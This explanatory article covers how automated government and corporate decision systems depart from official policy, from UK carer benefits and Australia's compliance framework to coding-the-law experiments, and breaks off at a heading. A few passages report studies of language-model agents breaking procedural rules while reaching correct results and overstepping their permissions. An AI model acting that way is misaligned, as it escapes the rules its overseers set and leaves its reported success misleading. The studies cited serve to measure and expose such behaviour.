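# How AI decision systems drift from official policy, and how the drift is found and corrected

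## What counts as a departure from official policy?

Automated decision systems are software that applies written rules to individual cases. Governments use them to calculate benefits, sort visa applications and find overpayments, and companies use them to screen job applicants and grant refunds. Official policy is whatever an organisation has a public duty to apply, whether a statute, a regulation, published guidance or a company's own rules. A departure is any case in which a system's decision, or the way the system reached it, differs from what official policy requires.

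Some departures are ordinary bugs, but in many others the program does exactly what its designers intended, and the mistake is in the instructions they worked from. To find such a mistake, an investigator has to trace a rule from the law to the person whose payment stops.

### One rule, from statute to payment

Carer's Allowance is a benefit in England and Wales, worth £83.30 a week in 2025/26, for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. By statute the carer must not be "gainfully employed". Regulations define that phrase by an earnings limit, which since April 2025 has been £196 a week after tax and expenses. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole week's allowance. The meaning has already shifted a little between the statute and the regulations, because the limit uses earnings as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for time spent caring,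 which is what the policy names. The limit equals 16 hours' pay at the minimum wage, so a carer on twice that wage reaches it after about eight hours. Sayce (2025), in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, a report commissioned by the UK government, called it "a very imperfect proxy".

Many carers work irregular shifts. Under a second regulation, an official may replace a week's actual earnings with an average if pay fluctuates. The average covers one full cycle of work if there is a recognisable cycle, and otherwise five weeks or any other period that gives a more accurate figure. If a carer earns £150 in each of four weeks and £240 in the fifth, the average is £168, which puts the carer under the limit in all five weeks. Without averaging, the fifth week is £44 over the limit and the carer owes £83.30. The word "may" gives the official discretion, the power to choose among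 lawful outcomes after weighing the case.

Published guidance comes next. The government's website told carers that it might average their earnings, but didn't give the period. The level below that is instructions that the public does not see. In software projects these are the business rules, the detailed instructions that engineers use to build a system and usually to test it. For Carer's Allowance they were staff instructions from 2020, which relied on a narrow reading of a 2012 tribunal decision. They set such strict conditions for averaging that several officials told Sayce they had never had a case. Sayce found the instructions inconsistent with the regulations.

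Software played a modest part. It raised alerts from the tax authority's earnings data, and an algorithm chose which alerts staff would check. The team that handled them did not routinely average earnings before finding a carer over the limit, so these officials almost never used the discretion the regulation gave them.

No step in this chain required a software error. The Department for Work and Pensions accepted, in its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, that the averaging guidance had misstated the law from 2015 until summer 2025. The misstatement began five years before the instructions that Sayce singled out. The UK government has since launched a reassessment that it expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of tens of thousands of carers.

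### A working program for the wrong rule

People made the final decisions on Carer's Allowance. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss job-search duties, leaves much more to a program with fixed rules. For Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the consultancy compared the law, the operational policy, the business rules and the code. (An updated version replaced this June statement in September 2025, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page.)

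The department had announced three "IT defects", which together affected at least 1,326 people. Deloitte found that in two of them, the code was working as its designers had built it in 2018, but the designers had translated the policy badly. Deloitte called this paradoxical because the finding raised confidence in the system's technical stability but lowered confidence in its rules.

The larger problem was that the system left out a step required by law. Under several provisions of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department or a delegate must make an active decision before a penalty applies. Deloitte found no evidence that the system had ever provided for that decision, and could not trace the business rules to the tests in the Act. Checking the program against its business rules could therefore have missed the problem. Deloitte gave no legal opinion but warned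 of ultra vires outcomes, meaning decisions outside the legal power of the body that makes them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, found cancellations under the framework unlawful, according to the policy site Austaxpolicy.

### Three kinds of system

Fixed rules are only one way to link business rules to decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five classes, grouped into three broader kinds.

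In a fixed-rule system, such as the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, programmers write every rule. An auditor can in principle compare the code with the statute, although thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

A statistical score comes from a model that has learned from past records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which gives recorded facts different weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can read the weights, but no weight corresponds to a clause in a law. Even experts cannot read the logic that more complex models learn, so they have to test the models' behaviour instead.

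Language-model systems often get their business rules from a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary prose. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on language models, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language-model agent also acts through software tools, for example by issuing a refund.

The upper links of the chain are the same for all three. If guidance misreads a statute, the error can reach a prompt as easily as a program, so the British and Australian cases are relevant to learned models at every step above the code. They offer little evidence about errors that begin inside a model. Researchers often overlook such differences between types of system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers on AI in government, chosen from the most cited, and found that 31% motivated their work with one type of system but studied another, while 41% drew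 conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

### The gap as a set

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, wrote a formal definition for language-model agents that also fits the other two kinds. A state, σ, is a snapshot of everything relevant to a case: the records, the conversation so far, the system's settings. An action, a, is a concrete step, such as cancelling a reservation with a refund. A policy is a function that returns "permit" or "deny" for every pair of state and action. Let S be the specified policy, the one that the agent's written instructions amount to, and R the required policy, the one it ought to apply. The gap is the set of pairs on which they disagree:

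Gap(S, R) = {(σ, a) : S(σ, a) ≠ R(σ, a)}

One example is an airline rule that has an agent offer $50 if a flight is delayed and the customer asks to change the booking. The airline meant to compensate anyone with a delayed flight. If a delayed customer doesn't want to change the booking, the written rule (S) denies the $50 payment but the intended policy (R) permits it, so paying that customer belongs to the gap between S and R.

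Choi and colleagues define R broadly, to include business logic and even customer satisfaction. Official policy is narrower. If the airline had published the rule with the unwanted condition in it, an agent that refused the $50 would have departed from the airline's wishes, but not from any rule it had a public duty to apply. For a government agency, R has to come from the law and the published rules, and somebody has to write it out independently of the system. That statement of the correct decision is the reference standard.

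Two different failures can produce a wrong result. In an execution failure, the system does not follow its written rules. In a specification failure, the system follows them, but the rules misstate what policy requires; Choi and colleagues call this an "alignment failure". For a decision with two possible results, such as paying or stopping, the combinations are these:

| | Result matches official policy | Result differs from official policy |
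|---|---|---|
| System follows the business rules | Correct result | Specification failure |
| System breaks the business rules | Correct result despite the rules | Execution failure |

A test against business rules can distinguish the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right, which is how the Australian program could run for years as a technical success. Cases in the lower left cell also arise in practice. An official who ignored the 2020 instructions and averaged a carer's pay would belong there.

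Australia also had a case that was close to a pure execution failure. In September 2024 the department paused one type of cancellation. The instruction was unambiguous, but 45 more people still lost their payments. The department blamed errors in its internal processes.

Choi and colleagues identified three recurring forms of specification failure in airline and retail rulebooks: a list of examples that the agent treats as complete, a ban with a missing exception, and a condition that makes a decision depend on something irrelevant. All their examples make the agent too strict with the customer. The Australian program was instead too permissive, because it allowed a penalty that the Act forbids until someone has made a decision.

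### From a set to a rate

A set of pairs does not show how often each pair arises. To measure how often the system departs from policy, an auditor compares its results in a sample of real cases with the results policy requires. The outcome gap is the share of cases in which the two differ. The process gap is the share in which a step that policy requires, such as weighing a person's circumstances, did not happen. Unlike the set of pairs, both rates count execution failures as well as specification failures.

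In a hypothetical example, policy allows a benefit to end only if a person's earnings exceed a limit and an official has weighed the person's circumstances. The system ends the benefit whenever earnings exceed the limit, which happens in 400 of 10,000 cases. It skips the required weighing in all 400, and in 60 of them weighing would have saved the payment.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
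| Outcome gap, all cases | 60 / 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Outcome gap, cancellations | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Process gap, cancellations | 400 / 400 | 100% |

All three figures are correct. An agency that reported only the first could describe its system as 99.4% accurate, even though no one whose benefit it cancelled had received the consideration that policy promises. The formal definition can give either gap, depending on what the state σ includes. All 400 cancellations count toward the gap if σ records whether anyone weighed the case, but only 60 do if σ holds just the earnings and circumstances and R gives the result that weighing would have produced.

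The figure of 60 is also uncertain, because it assumes that weighing has one right answer, but discretion often allows several. In a 2003 appeal about averaging, which Sayce cites, the judge held that there may be "no necessarily 'right' answer". If one panel of reviewers would have saved 40 payments and another 90, the outcome gap among cancellations would be between 10% and 22.5%, while the process gap would be 100% with either panel.

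Tests of language-model agents show the same split. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, earned a perfect score for the end result. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one procedural rule. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached through violations, and puts it at about 27% of GPT-5's successes and as much as 78% of a Mistral model's. These counts include both grave and trivial violations. In one case from the first study, the agent did a sum correctly in text instead of calling the required calculator. A skipped hearing and a skipped calculator call count equally toward a process gap, so the rate means little unless the reader knows which steps were skipped.

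### What "drift" means

A departure can exist from a system's first day. Drift is a departure that appears or grows over time because the policy, the system, the data or the way the system is used has changed. Two of the Australian defects went unnoticed until July 2023, but they were not drift because they had existed since the launch in July 2018. In February 2024 the department found that its repairs had introduced a new defect, which affected 73 people. This was drift because the repairs had changed the system. A thorough check before launch could have caught the first two defects, but only a check after the repairs could have caught the new one.

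Engineers use "drift" differently. "Model drift" usually means that a learned model loses accuracy after training, because the data it receives or the relation between data and outcome has changed. A model can remain just as accurate and still depart from official policy when a legislature amends the law. "Policy" also has a different meaning in machine learning, where it is the rule by which a system selects its actions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) uses "policy drift" in that sense. In its simulation of 500 periods, a trading system reacts to costs six times as strongly from period 300 onwards, while staying inside its hard limits and perhaps without losing any profit. The drift is from behaviour that the institution validated, which may or may not have matched any official policy.

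*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to describe agents that overstep their permissions during a single task. In tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in roughly 83–86% of runs. This regularity suggests a persistent fault more than a change over months.

Political scientists use "drift" in a third sense. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used "policy drift" to explain how American social programmes could keep their structure yet protect people less well as society changed. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, define it as political actors deliberately holding rules in place while circumstances alter the rules' effects. Their example is the US minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value until Congress acts. A computer that applied the unchanged minimum wage exactly would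 have an outcome gap of zero. The paper contrasts drift with conversion, in which actors redirect a rule to a new purpose, as corporations did when they turned the Sherman Antitrust Act against labour unions.

Carer's Allowance has examples of both. Parliament created the benefit in 1976, when most carers had no paid job. Its weekly earnings test remains, although according to the Department for Work and Pensions 17% of recipients have earnings, and two in five of those work hours that vary from week to week. This mismatch resembles Hacker's drift, at least if ministers saw it and chose to leave it, and a system that applied the rules perfectly would reproduce it. The 2020 staff instructions are an example of the other kind, because they narrowed a power that the regulations had left wide. An auditor could have found that change by comparing decisions with the regulations.

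## What did earlier research say about policy and practice?

Political scientists studied the gap between law and practice well before computers made many of the decisions. Their early work focused more on whole programmes than on individual cases, and looked at programmes that a legislature had approved and funded but that did not produce the promised results. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) dates implementation from when a law has been passed and funded, so a proposal that never became law counts as a different kind of failure.

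### The arithmetic of joint action

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) traced a federal project in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and the company that leased the terminal was to hire minority workers. The project had money, local goodwill and little open conflict, as *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) points out, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

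Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of agreements that the project needed. They counted 70. If each approval has a probability p and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is p multiplied by itself 70 times. Even at 99% each, that comes to about one half:

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495

They proposed having fewer steps between the policy and its intended result. The agency could have paid employers a wage subsidy for each minority worker they hired, instead of financing buildings and waiting for jobs to follow.

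Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the model left out how people respond to a refusal. They can ask again, bundle several approvals into one request, start a bandwagon in which each approval makes the next more likely, or scale the policy down. The table shows how the first two tactics would change the Oakland number if a second request had the same chance as the first and a bundle of seven approvals were as easy to win as a single one.

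| Chance of each approval | 70 approvals, one try each | 70 approvals, up to two tries each | Ten bundles of seven, one try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5% | 99.3% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 83.9% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49.5% | 34.9% |

A single retry is enough to raise the chance of success from near zero to one half. Scaling the policy down is a less clear success, because the resulting programme may no longer be the one the legislature passed.

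The arithmetic shows how small risks accumulate, but it can't predict how many programmes will fail. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The early studies also focused so heavily on failures that the field became known as "misery research", according to *Never the twain shall meet?*, a later comparison of two research traditions.

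The chain from statute to payment resembles the Oakland chain, since each step gives someone a chance to get the rule wrong. One large difference is that a refused approval stops a project, and everyone involved knows it, while work continues after someone misreads a regulation. The British guidance on averaging carers' earnings misstated the law for about ten years while officials went on deciding cases. Bowen's retries depend on someone noticing the first failure, and in that case nobody with the power to correct the guidance did so.

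### Policy made at the front desk

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) examined policy from the bottom up, starting with the welfare workers, police officers and teachers who deal with the public directly. These "street-level bureaucrats" have discretion and more cases than they can handle properly. To cope, they sort people into familiar types, ration their attention and settle into routines. Lipsky argued that these workers' habits "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

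*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials at the Dutch student grants office once used their discretion. One head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. Officials might also give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. It is hard to say whether such decisions departed from official policy, because the education ministry regarded a grant as a favour and the rules left officials a great deal of room. An auditor would have had no reference standard for the right amount, but could still have found the unequal treatment by comparing similar applicants.

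Lipsky doubted that stricter orders would solve the problem, since overloaded staff find ways around them. He favored giving clients more say over the service and having colleagues hold one another to professional standards. The Dutch state relied more on formal checks. Supervisors signed decisions, municipal lawyers reviewed some of them before they went out, and citizens could object and then go to court. Each of these checks covers one decision at a time, which suits errors that vary between officials.

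### An agency with aims of its own

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a second article in 1989, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast placed the problem at the level of the agency, which they treated as having preferences of its own. They used "bureaucratic drift" to mean an agency moving policy away from the bargain struck by the coalition that passed the law.

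A legislature may be unable to reverse an agency's drift from the law. Suppose the generosity of a benefit runs from 0 to 10. One chamber prefers 3, the other prefers 7, and they compromise on 5. The agency then runs the programme at 7. The first chamber wants to return to 5, but the second has what it wanted and blocks any correcting law. The agency can move policy to any point between 3 and 7 without both chambers agreeing to undo the change. If it went to 9, both would gain from a law that brought the benefit back to 7.

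Punishing the agency afterwards is therefore unreliable, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast emphasised procedures that the legislature imposes in advance. If an agency must announce its plans, hear the people affected and justify its decision with evidence, it cannot easily complete a change before the coalition can respond. The groups that the law was meant to help can warn the coalition before the change is final, and courts can enforce the procedures.

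Hacker's policy drift occurs when society changes around a rule, whereas bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency changes how it applies one. The 2020 staff instructions on carers' earnings look like bureaucratic drift, but the theory also requires a motive. The instructions rested on a narrow reading of a tribunal decision, which could have been an honest mistake. Comparing the agency's decisions with the regulations would not show whether it had a motive or made a mistake.

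### From the front desk to the design team

By 2002, Bovens and Zouridis thought that Lipsky's account was going out of date for large agencies that apply detailed if-then rules to thousands of cases. They did not claim this about teaching, nursing or street policing.

Their main example is again the student grants office. It installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the step before it, so officials had less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer made the decisions. A person looked at a case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

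Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, the middle one screen-level and the last one system-level. In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion belongs to the designers, lawyers and computer specialists who turn the law into a program. They choose definitions for vague terms and decide which databases to connect. These choices require judgment, just as a caseworker's do. In experiments, programmers who code the same law do not all write equivalent programs.

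Bovens and Zouridis are at their most optimistic when they write that implementation of the law "has virtually been perfected". The claim has some merit, because the sight of an applicant's car can't influence a program that applies fixed rules. They also cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found better legal quality in decisions that expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) fully supported. Most of the errors came where the support was incomplete and staff relied on it too much.

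But the grants system itself is a counterexample. An administrative court rejected the way its designers had translated the rules on students' travel expenses. This was a specification failure, and automation had nearly perfected only the execution of the rules.

The outcome gap is smaller partly because the legislature also removed a consideration that the computer could not handle. Until 1990, Dutch prosecutors could reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing. A new law then took ordinary traffic offences out of the criminal courts, set fixed fines and removed that possibility. A system that ignores a missing sign now follows official policy exactly. Bovens and Zouridis warned that excessive rigidity can be as arbitrary as favouritism.

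Earlier researchers proposed controls aimed at the design of the software. Parliament would review how an agency planned to translate new rules into software, and auditors would inspect the result. Hardship clauses would let citizens raise circumstances that the program left out. Agencies would also put their decision trees online so anyone could check how they had interpreted the law.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) is by two of the same researchers and a colleague who had studied Dutch child benefit and income tax in 2015 and 2016. It reports that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. The decision rules were "virtually untraceable", even though both were fixed-rule systems, which ought to be the easiest kind to inspect. Programmers had added to the software for so many years that even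 the agencies' own experts could not separate the legal rules from the rest of the process. This undermines the proposal to put decision trees online, because an agency would first have to isolate the rules.

Mistakes had also become harder to undo. The tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use that figure to decide means-tested benefits. When an agency retracted a decision, some systems could not delete it, so staff could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

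The later work suggests that discretion moved only partly to designers. Zouridis and colleagues discuss 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff kept some freedom to interpret rules, but that the computer system hid it. In complex areas of law, staff can still influence a decision through the information they enter. Data analysts, a newer group, look for patterns that show which cases to check. Ministers and senior managers formally approve what analysts and developers propose, but Zouridis and colleagues knew of no systematic study of whether democratic control over developers had become stronger since 2002. They also did not cover artificial intelligence, so their findings about lost rules and permanent errors come from conventional software.

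### One reading, copied into every case

A program lacks the motives described by Lipsky and by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, such as advancing a career, clearing a backlog or making a benefit more or less generous. However, a fixed-rule program does apply a single reading of each rule to everyone.

Suppose 100 officials share a set of cases equally, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading a certain rule. Then suppose one program replaces them all, and its designers have the same 5% chance of misreading the rule.

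| | 100 officials | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of cases decided wrongly | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 2.2 percentage points | 21.8 percentage points |
| Chance that no case is wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that every case is wrong | practically zero | 5% |

The average number of errors is the same, but the officials will almost certainly make a few, while the program will make either none or an error in every case. People also discover the errors differently. If two neighbours in the same position receive different answers from two officials, at least one of them has a reason to complain. The program gives both the same answer, which removes this clue that something is wrong. The consistency is still valuable. Haim (2024) notes in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that in many US programmes with large caseloads, the outcome has depended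 heavily on who decides the case.

Officials are not always independent of one another. The British instructions on averaging gave all staff the same mistaken reading, which put them close to the right-hand column, although an official could still have ignored the instructions in a deserving case. Among learned systems, a statistical score behaves like the fixed-rule program because it applies the same weights to everyone. A language model may answer the same case differently on two occasions, so it can reintroduce some of the variation between officials, but not their independence.

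In a fixed-rule system, Lipsky's theory applies mainly to the designers and to the staff who handle cases the computer rejects, because workload still affects them. The routines he described can also enter a learned model through its training data. If the old grants office had trained a model on its past decisions, the model would have learned to give women smaller grants.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's theory still applies to the agency that owns the software. Leaders who want a stricter policy can change a setting and be sure that the change will apply to every case, which no memo to staff could guarantee. The legislature would then need the early warning that procedures are supposed to give. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed legislative rule and invite comments, but they can issue guidance without doing so. According to Haim, it is unclear whether an algorithm that binds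 the officials who decide cases is a legislative rule or guidance. If it counts as guidance, an agency could change its policy in code without notifying anyone outside the agency.

Haim argues that courts and legislatures have only a marginal influence on agencies, and that agencies' own quality checks have sometimes done more to improve accuracy and consistency. Such checks would have caught the error in Carer's Allowance only if the reviewers had consulted the law itself.

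### A ratchet in US welfare

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that automated welfare systems tend to drift towards control under certain conditions. Welfare agencies both support people and police them, and the same software can serve either purpose. In what Dedyaev calls an "institutional ratchet", ordinary budget politics favours policing, because officials can count the money they save and the violations they detect but find it hard to count the crises they prevent. Moving a system back towards support then takes a lawsuit, a new statute or a public scandal.

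The main sign of a system's position on this scale is who bears the loss from a false positive, a case that the system flags wrongly. In a supportive system the state bears it, for example by helping someone who would have managed without help, while in a controlling system the recipient loses a benefit or receives a penalty. Dedyaev coded six state and county systems on this and five other features, including the quality of appeals and the role of human judgement. The coding covers 14 points in time and draws on 52 documents.

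New York's labour department publicly said it had prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked it to. This fits the claim that control produces politically useful numbers, whether or not they are accurate.

Other cases limit the theory. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. The system did not move towards control in four years, despite severe budget pressure. Washington State's legislature twice passed ordinary legislation strengthening support for young people leaving foster care. Dedyaev concludes that the ratchet operates only where a system can impose sanctions, human oversight is weak or comes after the algorithm's output, and the law increasingly entrenches the arrangement. Yet Dedyaev codes Illinois's scheme for assigning Medicaid patients to health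 plans as having drifted, although it allocates people and does not punish them.

The central case is MiDAS, a Michigan system that falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Dedyaev contrasts the single administrative decision that started it with the nine years of legal and legislative action and $20 million settlement that followed. The paper's own timeline weakens this contrast because it dates the automated fraud findings to 2013–2015, so much of the later effort went into compensation and legal liability rather than switching off the automation. The launch and the first of those findings both date to 2013, so the system seems to have departed from policy from the beginning rather than drifted. The paper also attributes MiDAS to the pandemic, which began several years after the system launched, and this error undermines one of the comparisons used to rule out crisis as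 the cause.

Dedyaev chose each case because it showed some part of the proposed mechanism, and coded all of them alone. Dedyaev also acknowledges that disputes leave more documents than quiet changes do. The study therefore provides evidence that systems can move towards control and stay there, but it does not estimate how often they do. Such movement is not always a departure from official policy, since Illinois wrote its scheme into statute.

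McGuinness, also writing in 2026, proposes a framework but doesn't test it in a comparable way. The framework traces legal authority from a statute's purpose through delegation to the moment when a system acts, and separates "delegation drift" from "performance drift". McGuinness illustrates it with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. One well-known failure can clarify the categories but can't establish whether they predict anything. To test either account of drift, researchers would need to sample decisions from the same system repeatedly and check each sample against the law in force at the time.

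## What goes wrong when policy is written as code?

When discretion moves from caseworkers to a design team, much of it turns into small technical choices, and the people making them may not realise they are deciding policy. A statute can leave a detail open until a case depends on it, but a programmer has to settle it before the first case arrives, because the software will do something in every case whether or not anyone has thought about it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, worry that designers of automated traffic enforcement must make in advance every decision that an officer or judge would otherwise make in context. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues more broadly that a legal rule works only when someone interprets it in the circumstances of a case, a step that disappears when code executes itself.

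### Details that the text leaves open

Suppose a benefit stops when a person's "weekly earnings exceed $200", and a claimant earns $867 a month. The program must convert the monthly earnings to a weekly figure, and three plausible methods give different results.

| Conversion | Weekly earnings | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 4 | $216.75 | Yes |
| Multiply by 12, divide by 52 | $200.08 | Yes |
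| Multiply by 12, divide by 365, multiply by 7 | $199.53 | No |

Rounding can change the answer again. If the second program rounds to the nearest dollar before comparing, $200.08 becomes $200, which does not exceed the limit. Legislators can prescribe the conversion and the rounding, but they can't foresee every detail a program will need.

The choice of period matters most when pay is irregular, as it is for many recipients of Carer's Allowance. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from annual income as if people had earned it evenly through the year.

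Data can also be missing. If an employer's report doesn't arrive, the program can treat earnings as zero, reuse last month's figure or stop the payment until someone supplies the number. Treating earnings as zero favours the claimant, while stopping the payment favours the agency. The statute may not cover the situation, and a database may turn a blank into a zero without anyone choosing that result.

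If the designers forget an exception, the program denies it to everyone. Vague words such as "hardship" have to become a number, a question on a form or a referral to a person. The program also needs a unit of decision, the thing each test applies to, such as a person, a household, a debt or a week. The choice of unit caused trouble in both of the experiments below and in the Medicaid renewals of 2023, though it may seem uncontroversial.

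### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can turn the same law into code that gives very different results, even for a speed limit, which looks like the easiest law to automate because the program only has to compare two numbers. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, each working alone, write software to find violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

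The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the assignment, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled realistic speed limits by hand. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law" and gave another a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy.

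The students had to decide how many offences a driver commits while staying above the limit. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and a driver exceeds the limit three times: for 40 seconds (peaking at 4 mph over), 5 seconds (2 mph over) and 75 seconds (12 mph over).

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 120 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
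| Each stretch longer than 10 seconds | 2 |
| Each stretch that peaks at least 5 mph over | 1 |
| Each stretch that peaks at least 15 mph over | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the first program would issue 1,200 tickets for the same driving, while the others would issue as many as before. The penalty would depend on a hardware setting that no legislator chose. Police officers with speed guns never faced this problem, because they take only a few readings of any one car.

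The experiment measured how far the programs disagreed, but it could not give an error rate because there was no reference standard for what counts as one offence. The groups of students also worked from different instructions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some students, especially in the "letter of the law" group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

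Police officers usually tolerate 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica. A program that fines a driver for going 1 mph over follows the statute but breaks with ordinary practice. It departs from official policy only if the police have published their tolerance as guidance. During the recorded commute, hills pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would have penalised a driver who was trying to comply.

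Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote many such laws expecting some leniency, and that agencies should preserve it by keeping people involved somewhere in an automated process. They accept that consistent enforcement can also reduce bias among officers. Some designers have built a tolerance into the machine. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. This keeps some of the leniency and applies it equally to everyone, but someone still has to decide how long the grace period should be.

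When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other student said she would if she could build in a back door for herself. The researchers concluded that an official with rule-making authority should settle the details, and that agencies should write a specification and test the software rigorously. The students had no legal training, so the experiment did not show whether adding a lawyer to the team would help.

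### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on this question in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave 15 teams a short excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a web page that questions a member of the public and predicts whether the excerpt applies. Five teams were single programmers, four were pairs of programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The 19 programmers were students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the six law students had worked in legal jobs.

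Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that are normally still owed afterwards: debts from fraud or theft, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student loans. A student loan can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and their dependants.

The researchers chose this text because part of it is clear and part is vague. Courts all agree that each debt must be judged separately, so a parent who owes child support may still be able to cancel a student loan. They disagree about undue hardship. Most federal appeals circuits use the *Brunner* test, under which debtors must prove that they cannot repay while keeping a minimal standard of living, that their situation is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances.

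To check the clear part, Escher and colleagues tested every tool on hypothetical debtors with several kinds of debt. Thirteen of the 15 tools gave wrong or incomplete advice.

| Result | Programmers only (9 teams) | Programmer and law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice on all three kinds of debt | 1 | 1 |
| "Undue hardship" made stricter than the courts' tests, or left out | 1 | 5 |
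| "Undue hardship" left for the user or an outside lawyer to interpret | 6 | 1 |
| "Undue hardship" defined from an unrelated law | 2 | 0 |

Many of the errors on the clear part came from choosing the wrong unit of decision. Some teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy, so their tools stopped when a user reported owing child support, before asking about the student loan. Other teams read the three kinds of debt as linked, so that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in a course. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it as the meaning of the text.

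The programmers trusted the statute's wording and did little legal research. They spent a median of 7 minutes researching online, compared with 31 for the law students. Two teams searched for "undue hardship", found a definition in disability law, which concerns employers, and copied it into a tool for debtors. Three teams came across the *Brunner* test but left it out because they wanted to stay close to the text. Repeating the statute's words leaves the user to guess what the courts mean by them.

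Teams with a law student failed for another reason. The law students explained the statute correctly in discussion, then wrote an outline or flowchart for their partners to program. Several outlines did not say what to do if a user had two kinds of debt, and one flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud. The programmers treated these documents as final, and some resisted spoken corrections that were not in the outline.

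The outlines had become business rules, and a program could follow them and still misstate the law, as in the Australian system that Deloitte examined. The experiment also produced execution failures. In at least one team, the programmer removed some paths from the law student's flowchart and added others. Law students could have caught such changes by testing the finished tool, but in three of the six mixed teams they took no part in the testing. One team saw an error, tried slightly different inputs, did not see the error again and declared the tool fixed.

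One of the two successful teams was a pair of programmers. One programmer thought the three kinds of debt were linked, but the other looked up the excerpt, found an explanation by a consumer law organisation and persuaded the first that they were not. In the second team, the law student learned how the web page worked and wrote the final instructions in a form close to code. That team's program combined separate advice on each debt into one answer.

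Each group had only one success, so the experiment cannot show whether adding a lawyer helps. One more success among the mixed teams would have doubled their rate from 17% to 33%. The experiment does show that working with a law student for a few hours does not guarantee a correct program.

### Why the errors were harsh

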